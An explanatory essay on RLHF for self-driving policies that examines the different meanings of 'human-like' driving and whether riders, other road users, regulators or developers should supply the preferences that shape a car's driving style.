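# Whose preferences should define human-like driving in learned driving policies

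## How a driving policy is trained on human judgements

A self-driving car's driving style includes how closely it follows other vehicles, how hard it brakes and how early it changes lanes. Developers can tune this style using human judgements. People compare or score short stretches of driving, a model learns to predict their judgements, and further training shifts the car towards driving that the model predicts people will favour. The usual aim is "human-like" driving, which roughly means driving that passengers and other road users find familiar and predictable.

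Suppose two experienced drivers watch a clip in which a car comes up behind a slower one, stays in its lane until the gap is down to about 25 metres, and then pulls out to pass. One calls this natural and the other calls it rude, though neither has misread the scene. Training on the first judgement will make the car change lanes a little later, while training on the second will make it pull out sooner. Whose preferences should define human-like driving therefore depends on which of them the developer asks and, if the developer asks both, how it handles their disagreement.

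A driving policy is the learned function that turns what the car senses into a trajectory, which is the car's planned path and speeds over the next few seconds. "Trajectory" can also mean the recorded path of a real car. The two viewers are assessors, people whose comparisons, scores or corrections of driving help to train or test a policy. Papers also call them annotators, raters or labellers. A reward model is a second learned function that takes a trajectory and returns a number, which is high if the assessors would probably like the trajectory. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy to produce trajectories that the reward model scores highly.

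### Copying drivers and asking people

Most driving policies begin with imitation. Developers collect recordings of human driving, each of which pairs an observation $o_i$ (camera images, the car's own speed, a navigation command) with the trajectory $y_i$ that the driver then took. Training adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ until its plans lie close to the recorded ones:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

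where $L$ measures the gap between the two. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, survey what developers do after this stage and why they need to do anything. Small errors compound: a car that drifts slightly off centre can drift further until it leaves the road. The loss also misses much of what makes driving good. Two plans can lie equally far from the recorded one although the first brakes and accelerates for no reason and the second is smooth.

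A policy trained by imitation learns from the drivers in the recordings, so each driver counts in proportion to the data they contributed. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) model the recorded data as a weighted mixture of driving styles and argue that a policy trained on the mixture tends towards its most frequent behaviour. A minority style then hardly shows up in how the car drives.

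A further objection to learning manners from recordings is that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) makes this point. Someone who tailgates on the way to work may dislike sitting in a car that does it. With RLHF, people say what they want to see, so an assessor need not be able to drive that way, or to drive at all. Developers can therefore ask a wider range of people, and have to choose among them.

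### From pairs of clips to a tuned policy

Much of the later work on RLHF follows a method developed on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people two clips of a learning agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The paid assessors needed three to five seconds per pair. The researchers asked for comparisons because people answered more consistently than when they scored single clips.

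Training on human judgements normally starts from a base policy that can already drive. The developer lets it drive in simulation, or plan trajectories for recorded scenes, and cuts the results into clips. Assessors compare the clips in pairs, and each judgement becomes a label.

The developer then fits a reward model $r$ to the labels. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which turns the outcomes of paired contests into scores, much as chess ratings do. It gives the probability that an assessor prefers clip $a$ to clip $b$ as

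$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(a)-r(b))\big)}$$

Here $r(a)$ is the reward of the whole clip, usually the sum of the rewards at each moment in it. If two clips have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that probability to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Fitting means adjusting $r$ until the formula assigns high probability to the assessors' choices, in practice by minimising the sum of $-\log P(\text{chosen clip preferred to rejected clip})$ over all labels.

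The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding ten points to every clip would change nothing. The labels also don't show which moment of a clip earned the reward. An assessor who prefers one lane change to another may have liked the gap or the smooth steering, or may have disliked something in the other clip. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by collecting the reason along with the choice, and by penalising rewards that are very large or that change abruptly from one moment to the next.

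The formula includes $a$ and $b$ but not the person who compared them. If the same pair gets opposite answers, the model treats the difference as chance variation around one underlying reward. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% probability that an assessor answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes even when one clip is far better. This is sensible when the task has a right answer, such as hitting a ball in a video game. But when people compare lane changes, some of the disagreement that the model treats as error will be differences of opinion about driving.

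Last comes the tuning. A reinforcement learning algorithm lets the policy produce trajectories, scores them with the reward model, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Left to itself this goes wrong, because the reward model is reliable only for driving similar to the clips that assessors saw, and a policy that strays far from them may find trajectories that score well and that no assessor would like. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, met the same difficulty with text and subtracted a penalty for moving away from the base model. In driving terms, with $\pi$ the tuned policy and $\pi_0$ the base policy, the policy maximises

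$$R(\tau) = r(\tau) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(\tau \mid o)}{\pi_0(\tau \mid o)}$$

for a trajectory $\tau$ in a scene $o$. A trajectory that the tuned policy produces ten times as often as the base policy costs about $2.3\beta$ points. Averaged over everything the tuned policy does, the penalty equals $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

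Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep text coherent by holding the model close to the base model, since their assessors judged only style. Similarly, in driving, assessors judge the manner of driving while the base policy supplies the ability to stay on the road. But a base policy trained by imitation also carries the habits of the recorded drivers. Although $\beta$ looks like a technical setting, it also divides influence between those drivers and the assessors, with a larger value favouring the drivers.

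Li and colleagues measured something close to this trade-off while tuning a policy towards an aggressive style. They used an imitation term with an adjustable weight to keep the policy close to the base policy. As they lowered the weight from 0.1 to zero, the policy's plans became more aggressive, and the diversity of its plans for the same scene fell from 0.36 to 0.25 on their measure.

### The lane-changing study of 2024

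*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Lane Changing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a small, early application to cars, carried out entirely in the traffic simulator SUMO. The base policy chose among five actions (change left, change right, keep the lane, accelerate, brake). It learned from a hand-written reward rather than by imitating anyone. The reward was minus 10 for a collision, minus 1 for each lane change, and a bonus for driving fast within the limit.

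The researchers used this policy to collect 6,000 sets of lane-change clips, with each clip lasting five seconds in one scenario and eight in the other. They showed the clips to people who already preferred either conservative or aggressive driving. If an assessor preferred conservative driving, the conservative clip was labelled 1 and the aggressive clip 0. The labels were reversed for assessors who preferred aggressive driving. Assessors could skip a pair, and pairs they could not compare were left out of the training data.

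Wang and colleagues' reward model is a small recurrent network, a type suited to time series, that classifies clips as "preferred" or "not preferred". This differs from Bradley-Terry, under which a good clip that loses to a slightly better one can keep a high reward, since only the gap between the two rewards matters. The two-class model treats the losing clip as an example of driving that people do not want, however good it was.

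Wang and colleagues trained one reward model and one policy for each group. They tuned each policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using the learned reward in place of the hand-written one. Unlike Ziegler and colleagues, they used no explicit penalty for moving away from the original policy. They froze the layers that interpret the traffic scene and retrained only the last two. PPO also discourages any single update from changing the probability of an action by more than about 20%, though many small updates can still add up to a large change.

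To test the result, the researchers took a measure of driving style from the labels. In more than 85% of cases, the aggressive assessors preferred lane changes that began less than 40 metres behind the vehicle ahead, while the conservative assessors preferred more than 40 metres in over 90% of cases. The researchers therefore used 40 metres as the dividing line, ran each policy 1,000 times and counted the lane changes on either side of it.

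In the first scenario, a parked car blocked the lane. The aggressive policy made 49.1% more lane changes within 40 metres than the base policy did, and the conservative policy made 6.7% more beyond 40 metres. In the second scenario, with moving traffic, these increases were 27.4% for the aggressive policy and 35.5% for the conservative one. The 6.7% increase may be small only because the base policy already pulled out early in most runs with the parked car, which would have left little room for an increase.

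All four shifts go in the right direction, which was not guaranteed. When Christiano and colleagues trained an agent on human labels to play the Atari game Qbert, it never got past the first level. Wang and colleagues showed that a policy can learn a preference from a group of assessors, but the labels supplied both the training signal and the line on the road that defined success, and the comparison included no recordings of real drivers. Ziegler and colleagues had warned of a similar problem in their own work. Testing a model on the people who trained it shows that the model fits their judgements, but not whether those judgements capture anything that matters. Wang and colleagues also present both tuned policies as human-like although they moved in opposite directions, which can be true only if "human-like" means "like some humans".

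Wang and colleagues do not appear to report how many assessors took part, where they came from or how much driving they had done. They may have been students or colleagues in Shanghai and Shenzhen, where the researchers worked, but that is a guess. The omission matters for interpreting the 40-metre line. A car doing 70 km/h reaches a parked vehicle 40 metres ahead in about two seconds. At the top speeds in the second scenario, a car doing 120 km/h takes about three seconds to close the same distance on a vehicle doing 72 km/h. Whether an assessor finds either gap bold or ordinary depends on the traffic they are used to.

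I would be at least as worried about collisions.

The learned reward replaced the entire hand-written reward, including its collision penalty. Assessors tended to leave clips with abnormal lane changes or potential collisions unlabelled, so the reward model had few examples of them. Wang and colleagues report no collision rates for the tuned policies.

### Methods since then

Few developers would now build the system this way. By the account of Yang and colleagues, most reinforcement learning on driving policies uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several trajectories for the same scene, scores each one and favours those that beat the group's average. Another family of methods drops the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy straight on pairs of a preferred trajectory $y^w$ and a rejected one $y^l$, by minimising

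$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^w \mid o)}{\pi_0(y^w \mid o)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^l \mid o)}{\pi_0(y^l \mid o)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward replaced by $\beta$ times the log ratio from the penalty. Like the original, it has no term for the assessor.

The larger change is in where the judgements come from. Scores now often come from fixed rules about collisions, comfort and progress, and preference pairs often come from rules or other models. Yang and colleagues note that fixed rules often miss whether a lane change is natural, which is what our two viewers disagreed about. *VL-DPO* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to make the comparisons. Combined with imitation of the trajectory that people rated best, this did better on a score based on human ratings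 than the same method with human preference pairs. But the human data provided only three pairs per scene, while the model provided up to eleven, so the result may reflect the number of comparisons as well as their quality. A developer who uses such a model's judgements also has little idea whose view of good driving they reflect.

The older method is still used alongside these newer ones. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) trains its RLHF baseline on side-by-side comparisons of two-second clips, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

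### Where the choice of people enters

Preferences most obviously enter a driving policy through recruitment. Wang and colleagues recruited people by their driving preferences, and the resulting policies reflected those preferences. A developer can also recruit assessors unintentionally. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) describes a method that learns from takeovers, the moments when a human takes control from the car. It treats driving in the six seconds before a takeover as a negative example and normal autonomous driving as an example to follow. Whoever sits behind the wheel therefore becomes an assessor, and if they tolerate a brusque lane change, the method treats it as an example to follow.

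The instructions given to assessors can matter as much as who the assessors are. One of the games Christiano and colleagues used was Enduro, a car race. They told their paid assessors to reward an agent that would "pass as many cars as you can", and the agent learned to overtake. For a second version, the researchers gave the feedback themselves, with the instruction to "stay even with other cars", and after roughly 1,300 comparisons the agent kept alongside the traffic for much of the time. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies the Bradley-Terry formula to driving but asks assessors which trajectory is more ethically appropriate. The same people might well answer differently if asked which trajectory feels more natural.

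Somebody then selects the clips that assessors will compare. In *DriveCritic* (2025), assessors compared a human driver's trajectory with an alternative. They chose the human one in 91.7% of pairs that involved a trade-off between lane-keeping and progress, but in just 60.4% of pairs that differed only in progress. A developer could therefore report strong or weak support for human driving by changing the mix of pairs. Assessors also cannot choose a way of driving that the base policy never produces.

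Dropping labels is a less visible choice. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded only the pairs that an assessor could not judge. Wang and colleagues let assessors skip both ties and pairs they could not judge. When an assessor skips a pair because both lane changes seem equally acceptable, that judgement is not recorded, and the reward model learns only from people who preferred one.

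Finally, someone has to combine the labels, and even people doing the same task often disagree. When Ziegler and colleagues themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Wang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of their two groups. It is more common to use a pooled reward, a single reward model fitted to all the judgements regardless of who gave them. A pooled reward can make a sharply divided group look as if it mildly agrees. It also gives more weight to people who label more, so an assessor who judges a thousand pairs has ten times the weight of one who judges a hundred.

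## What "human-like" driving can mean

The two viewers who judged a lane change at 25 metres may not have disagreed. The one who called it natural may have meant that most drivers do it, and the one who called it rude may have meant that a good driver wouldn't.

Work on driving policies uses "human-like" in at least four senses, and researchers can easily measure one but report another. The senses need different evidence, and only some need assessors.

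### Four senses and what would settle each

Typical driving is what a population of drivers, such as everyone who used a certain motorway last year, statistically does. Let $p_H(\tau \mid o)$ be the distribution of trajectories these drivers take in a scene $o$. A policy $\pi$ is human-like in this sense if its own distribution is close to $p_H$ in the scenes it will meet. The policy has to match the spread of behaviour as well as the average. If half the drivers pull out early for a parked van and half pull out late, a car that always pulls out halfway between drives like hardly any of them. Recordings of the right population are enough to judge whether a policy is typical. Assessors add nothing, because they would be guessing at frequencies that a roadside camera can measure.

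A policy passes for human if observers take its driving for a person's. This can be tested with a version of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which people watch clips of driving, half by humans and half by the policy, and say which are which. The policy passes if they do no better than chance. The test needs assessors only to tell the two apart, so whether they like the driving is irrelevant.

Passing for human is easier than driving typically. For an ideal observer who knows both distributions, the best possible success rate on a single clip is

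$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(p_H,\pi)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Suppose 30% of drivers cut a certain bend, the policy never does, and the two are otherwise identical. TV is then 0.3. The ideal observer labels every cut bend "human" and every other bend "machine", and is right 65% of the time. If the policy matched typical driving exactly, TV would be zero and nobody could catch it. But real observers may not notice how cars take bends. They would then score 50%, and the policy would pass without ever driving as 30% of people do.

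Wanted driving is how people want a car to drive when they are riding in it. For this meaning of "human-like", the quantity to measure is assessors' judgments, and the reward in the Bradley-Terry model estimates them. The best evidence would be repeated choices by people who have ridden in the car. Wanted driving need not resemble any person's driving, because riders might prefer a car that does something no human driver does.

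Careful and competent driving means driving as a good driver would. This standard is a minimum, so a policy can exceed it and still be human-like. One way to test for it is to run the policy and a model of a good driver through the same scenes and check that the policy does at least as well. The comparison doesn't need assessors, but somebody must first decide what a good driver does, and they can't determine that by polling riders about what they enjoy.

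### Wanting to be driven differently

Developers who personalise driving usually assume that people want a car to drive as they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption on 15 students. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. They later returned as passengers, and the simulated car took them through parts of the route in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and, without their knowledge, their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering because people in a pilot study had recognised their own drives by the simulator's quirks. The students rated each ride on, among other things, whether they would want it for everyday use and how similar it was to their own driving.

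The researchers scored each style's defensiveness by averaging measures such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed through a junction. The students tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). On each driving task, between 80% and 93% of them preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness score of the style they thought was their own correlated at 0.86 with the score of the style they preferred, but at only 0.40 with the score of their real style. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

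The data support a somewhat weaker claim than the headline. Nine of the 15 students preferred a different style on at least one of the four tasks, but the other six never did. The p-value is probably too small, because the significance test used around 60 data points from only 15 people. The 0.86 could also arise because the students rated preference and similarity in the same interview, and someone who enjoys a ride may decide for that reason that it resembles their own driving.

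The preference for more defensive driving was significant on only two tasks, a lane change with a fast car coming up in the next lane and a left turn after a stop light. When a slowing car ahead forced a lane change and no fast car was approaching in the next lane, the students on average chose a style more aggressive than their own. Commenting on a replay of their own driving, one student complained that the car "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

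People may want an automated car to time lane changes as they do themselves. Madigan, Louw and Merat (2018), in *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, had drivers overtake slower cars on a simulated British motorway. In one drive they overtook by hand, and in another they pressed the indicator lever and the automated car carried out the manoeuvre. The 24 drivers who signalled in every drive did so 3.16 seconds behind the slower car when driving themselves and 3.29 seconds behind it when the car was about to overtake for them, a difference that was not statistically significant. But this result covers only when drivers signalled, not how they wanted the car to carry out the manoeuvre. Madigan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Abe, Sato and Itoh, in which people trusted an automated car more when it steered out earlier and left more room around bicycles and scooters,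 even if they didn't drive that way themselves.

Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, ran a similar test on steering. They recruited 42 German drivers, ten of whom dropped out because of motion sickness. The rest rode along a simulated country road with more than 30 bends and four oncoming trucks. A "passive" style cornered gently and moved about 20 centimetres away from oncoming traffic. A "rail" style aimed for the centre of the lane, a "sportive" style cut the bends, and a replay repeated the participant's own steering. On a ten-point scale of ride comfort, the passive style averaged 8.4, the rail style 7.9, the replay 7.1 and the sportive style 5.8. Only 18% of the participants clearly recognised their own replay.

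Participants may have disliked the replays partly because the simulator driving was clumsy. Half of them had never used a simulator, and the researchers secretly recorded the drive for the first replay while participants thought they were getting to know the route. But the passive style had a real advantage with oncoming trucks, which made people significantly less relaxed in every other style. It also moved furthest out of the trucks' way.

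### What people call natural

Haselberger and colleagues also asked how natural the vehicle control felt. The lane-centred style scored 8.01 and the participants' own steering 7.98. Yet real drivers rarely keep to the centre of the lane. Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2024), in *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior*, measured 62 Germans on public roads and found that they drove on average about 15 centimetres to the right of centre through bends. An ideal observer would use such small differences in lane position to pick out the lane-centred car, but ordinary people tend to miss them. Passengers found the car as natural as their own driving, and only about a third of their answers correctly described it as driving "like on rails".

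Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers’ Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, studied both naturalness and comfort. In a moving simulator in Leeds, 24 drivers with British licences experienced three automated driving styles on about five miles of rural and village road. Two styles were recordings of real drivers, one defensive and one aggressive. The third, called Turner, was a neural network the researchers had trained on data from ten drivers. Participants rated comfort on one day and naturalness on another.

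They found the defensive recording the most comfortable. In their ratings at the end of each drive, they scored the aggressive recording and Turner about equally for comfort, but the aggressive recording higher for naturalness. Comfort and naturalness differed most clearly among the 11 participants who scored higher on a sensation-seeking questionnaire. They found the aggressive style about as natural as the defensive one, but still found the defensive one more comfortable. However, Peng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred the faster driving of people aged 25 to 35, so it isn't safe to assume that people want a gentler version of their own driving either.

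The question Peng and colleagues asked doesn't support their conclusion that people can tell human driving from a machine's. Their briefing sheet defined natural driving as the style "closest to your own driving", so a low rating meant that the driving was unlike the participant's own, which can easily be true of another person's driving. To test whether the driving passed for human, they would have needed to ask whether a person or a computer was driving.

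Turner is also an awkward choice to represent machine driving. It had learned from ten people, while each of the other styles came from one, so it was arguably the closest the experiment came to typical driving. Its speed fluctuated more often and more sharply than the speed in the defensive recording. The researchers point to the small amount of training data and the simple, hand-tuned controllers that carried out its plans. The low ratings may therefore reflect poor execution, and a better network trained on the same ten people might have scored well.

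The road study suggests that a questionnaire can't replace this simulator time. Haselberger and colleagues asked the 62 drivers about their habits and then measured how they drove a 72-kilometre route in a Porsche Cayenne fitted with sensors. Of the 1,080 correlations between six self-reported style scores and 180 measures of behaviour, 31 were significant at the 1% level, where chance alone would produce about 11. Most of the 31 concerned acceleration or its rate of change, and very few concerned how people took bends. The drivers' answers would have put 87% of them in the "careful" class, which did not match the impressions of the researchers in the passenger seat.

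The questionnaire was little better at predicting which driving style people prefer. In the simulator study, none of the significant correlations between its scores and the ratings of the automated rides reached 0.3. So a developer who screens assessors by asking whether they drive carefully learns little about how they drive, and perhaps not much more about what they will prefer.

### The careful and competent driver

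Regulators have mostly relied on a standard of careful, competent driving rather than on how people usually drive or what they like. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, refers to a "competent and careful" human driver. Neither phrase describes the average driver, who is sometimes tired, late or distracted by a phone.

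The terms "careful" and "competent" need much interpretation before anyone can test a car against them. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) defines "careful" as noticing risks in good time and "competent" as having excellent driving ability. It recommends building the reference driver from data on skilled and experienced drivers, and warns that a car modelled on an overly careful driver would hardly get anywhere. This approach still defines good driving by what certain people do, but those people are now the drivers in the reference data rather than the assessors.

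An annex to Regulation 157 describes two mathematical models of a competent and careful human driver. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested how competent and careful the models are, and concluded that they need substantial improvement before they are used in regulation. Among other problems, the models do not properly reflect that human drivers react faster when a conflict is more urgent.

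Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, object that simulated testing centres on avoiding collisions and has no comprehensive way to judge the rest of a car's behaviour. RLHF is mostly about that other behaviour, such as the lane change our two viewers judged, in which nobody was about to crash.

### Whose expectations the Reference Driver encodes

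The most developed version of the standard comes from Waymo, which operates driverless cars. Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a model based on research with TU Delft that appeared in *Nature Communications*. Waymo uses ReD to assess how well its own cars avoid crashes, and describes it as a "careful, competent human driver benchmark" that represents "reasonable expectations" of how such a driver responds to a conflict.

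*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying model. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to keep its expected surprise low. The model estimates another car's position and speed from the angle the car takes up in the driver's view and how fast that angle grows, but it doesn't detect growth below a threshold. It then generates a range of possible movements for the other car, giving more weight to those that respect traffic norms. If the current plan leads towards an outcome the driver would strongly dislike, such as a crash, surprise accumulates. Once the total crosses a threshold, the model searches for a new plan, weighing collision risk and safety margins against lost speed, leaving the lane and harsh braking or steering.

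The researchers adjusted the parameters by hand until the model behaved like people when a car ahead braked suddenly and when an oncoming car swerved into the driver's lane. They kept the same settings for a third situation, in which a car turns into the driver's path at a junction. The human data came from published braking studies, from driving records in the United States and Africa, and from volunteers in simulators in Leeds and in Guelph, Canada.

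So far, this is a good model of typical driving under threat. In Leeds, most participants crashed when the oncoming car swerved at a medium angle and headed straight for them. The model also crashed, in 82.3% of runs. When Schumann and colleagues let it evaluate ten times as many plans, the figure fell to 51.6%. The limit on planning is deliberate, because people under time pressure consider few options.

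A model of human behaviour should reproduce those crashes, but it is less clear that a benchmark of competence should. In Waymo's defence, a standard for human drivers shouldn't demand what no human could do, and a volunteer in a simulator is presumably sober and watching the road. But an attentive volunteer isn't necessarily a skilled driver, and the standard proposed in the survey of driver models was a skilled driver. Waymo may also run ReD with different settings from those in the 2025 paper.

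ReD's predecessor, NIEON, is a clearer example of this construction. Its name stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict, and it is built by taking ordinary human reactions and removing the effects of drink, drugs and distraction. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) uses it to judge Waymo's cars in reconstructed fatal collisions. NIEON gives a reasonable minimum for reaction time, but it doesn't address inconsiderate driving by someone who is sober and alert.

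The expectations in ReD therefore come from several groups, though nobody asked any of them for an opinion. The volunteers contributed their reflexes, and the researchers chose which traffic norms to include. The researchers acknowledge that such norms depend on culture, and included only those each scenario needed, such as staying in lane or giving way. *Competent Human Drivers Models for Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2025), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, makes the wider point that people expect fairness, politeness and short travel times as well as safety, and that the balance depends partly on local drivers. Waymo then decided to call the result "careful and competent", although the benchmark tests Waymo's own cars. It has released the research code for non-commercial use and is seeking agreement with regulators and standards bodies, so outsiders can at least check the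 choices.

Waymo considers it an advantage that ReD needs no human annotation and so might run on thousands of scenarios. That is reasonable for emergencies, where few people could tell from a clip whether a driver should have braked 0.3 seconds earlier. But for ordinary driving, having no annotation means that ReD leaves out the public's view of good manners.

### The rolling stop

At a stop sign with nobody around, many drivers slow to walking pace, look, and carry on. In early 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars in the United States because the test version of its driver-assistance software could do the same. Owners could enable the behaviour through a driving profile, and it applied at all-way stops when the car detected no one moving nearby. According to the recall notice filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator, failing to stop at a stop sign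 can make a crash more likely. Tesla disabled the function with a software update.

Tesla made the rolling stop a setting, so it in effect relied on what owners want from the car. The feature also had some support from typical driving, because so many people roll through stops. The regulator relied on what a careful driver does, which traffic law had already fixed for this situation, so it didn't matter how many drivers roll through or how many owners had chosen the profile. Passing for human played no part in the dispute, though people might well recognize a car as automated if it comes to a full stop at every empty junction.

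A collision-avoidance benchmark would not penalize a rolling stop at an empty junction, because there is no other road user to avoid. An imitation-trained policy would tend to learn the habit from its recordings. RLHF could teach either a rolling stop or a full stop, depending on the question raters are asked. Someone comparing two clips might pick the rolling stop as more natural, then pick the full stop when asked which one a driving examiner would pass. Both answers are honest, but pooling them in one reward model would produce a car that does something in between.

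### Naming the sense before choosing the people

Researchers running an RLHF study therefore have to specify which sense of "human-like" they intend before they can decide who should assess the driving. Wang and colleagues did not do this in their lane-changing study. They recruited people who liked conservative or aggressive driving and trained policies on those people's preferences, so they studied how people want a car to drive, although the assessors only watched clips. Calling the resulting policies human-like suggests that they drive as people typically do. To show that, the researchers would have needed recordings of real lane changes instead of assessors.

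Human-like driving can mean driving that passes for human, which the study could have tested by asking drivers in the surrounding traffic to guess whether a person or the software was driving. It can also mean careful and competent driving, but in that case a taste for aggressive lane changes would not have qualified someone to label clips.

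## Who has a claim to be asked

A lane change affects people outside the car as well as its riders. When the car in our viewers' clip pulled out at 25 metres, someone in the next lane may have had to brake, and neither viewer was in that person's position. If we define wanted driving as the driving people want while they ride in a car, we have already decided that riders are the ones to ask.

Riders and owners have the most obvious claim. Other drivers, pedestrians, cyclists, local residents, driving experts, the general public and the developer also have claims, and the claims conflict.

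### The argument for riders

Research on automated driving often takes the rider's side without arguing for it. *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance*, for example, describes automated driving style as patterns of vehicle control that occupants perceive. Spelled out, the argument for riders goes like this:

1. Riders use the car and pay for it.
2. Comfort is part of what they pay for, and they are the best judges of it.
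3. A car's driving style is mainly a matter of comfort.
4. Riders' preferences should therefore set the style.

Riders do pay, but the person who pays isn't always the person who rides. For example, a parent may buy a car that mostly carries teenagers. A robotaxi passenger pays for one trip in a company's car. The company can sell a seat and a quick trip, but it can't sell the right to make a cyclist brake. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law article, proposes regulating the congestion, pollution and road wear that robotaxi trips impose on others.

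The claim about comfort is the strongest part of the argument, because nobody outside the car feels its motion. Riders' comfort also protects other people to some extent, since riders who dislike close passes will prefer a car that gives pedestrians more room. In the simulator study *Risk Assessment by a Passenger of an Autonomous Vehicle Among Pedestrians*, passengers' sense of risk depended partly on how much room the car left a pedestrian.

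The argument fails where it treats style as mainly a matter of comfort, because style also divides risk and delay between the rider and everyone else. Suppose an assertive style is worth $b$ to the rider who chooses it, mostly in saved time, and costs other road users $c$ in total, mostly in braking and worry. A rider who chooses it alone gains $b$. If everyone chooses it, each person enjoys $b$ but also bears, on average, a cost of $c$ from other people's cars. Compared with a world where everyone rides gently, each person's gain is

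$$b - c$$

If $c$ is larger than $b$, everyone is worse off, but no rider has a reason to switch back alone, because they would lose $b$ without changing any other car. Someone who only walks bears part of the burden without getting any of the benefit.

Gentle driving can burden other people too. If a car waits six seconds longer than it needs to at a junction with five cars behind it, those drivers lose 30 seconds between them. So riders' preference for defensive driving, which Basu and colleagues found, would not by itself make them the right people to decide.

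Riders should still decide the parts of driving style that affect only them, but there are fewer of these than one might think. Even smooth braking may affect others. Some of the experts in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) pointed out that comfortable driving also affects how other road users interpret the car's actions.

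### Approving of a car and buying it

Research on unavoidable crashes gives strong evidence that people choose differently for themselves than for everyone. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents, each with 182 to 451 participants, about cars that could save pedestrians only by killing their own passengers. In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

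Participants were much less keen to own such a car. In one survey, they imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each of two cars, on a scale of 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. In another survey, people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points when they judged how moral it was, 50 when they considered it for other people's cars, and 33 when they considered buying it.

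Participants' median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell from 59 without regulation to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that requiring cars to minimise deaths could therefore lead to more of them, by delaying the adoption of a safer technology. This is probably the best practical argument for giving riders what they want, since a considerate car protects people only if it is used. But the evidence comes from hypothetical purchases, and the researchers say that attitudes may change.

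A later survey found a smaller gap between what people approve of and what they would buy. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan. Participants could choose a car that saved the most lives, saved its occupants, saved pedestrians, or chose at random. In the UK, 55.3% thought all cars should save the most lives, and 45.7% would choose that setting for their own car. In Japan, 54.6% wanted all cars to save pedestrians, and 56.9% would choose that setting for themselves.

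People's answers changed much more when the researchers asked them to imagine a young relative who would often be a passenger, and then one who would often be a pedestrian.

| Setting chosen for one's own car | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Save occupants, no relative mentioned | 23.4% | 15.6% |
| Save occupants, relative often a passenger | 57% | 40.2% |
| Save pedestrians, no relative mentioned | 23.4% | 56.9% |
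| Save pedestrians, relative often a pedestrian | 50% | 74.3% |

Even if a developer recruits a perfectly representative group, the same people can give different answers within a single survey depending on whether they are asked as parents of passengers or as parents of pedestrians.

Takaguchi and colleagues favour letting buyers choose the setting. In the UK, 74% of respondents said they were likely to buy a driverless car when no setting was mentioned, but only 47% did if every car had to save its occupants. In Japan, the figure fell from 82% to 60% if every car had to save pedestrians. However, the researchers did not ask how likely people were to buy a car with a choice of settings, so the benefit of offering one is an inference. A personal setting also lets the buyer decide how much a pedestrian's life counts, without giving the pedestrian a say.

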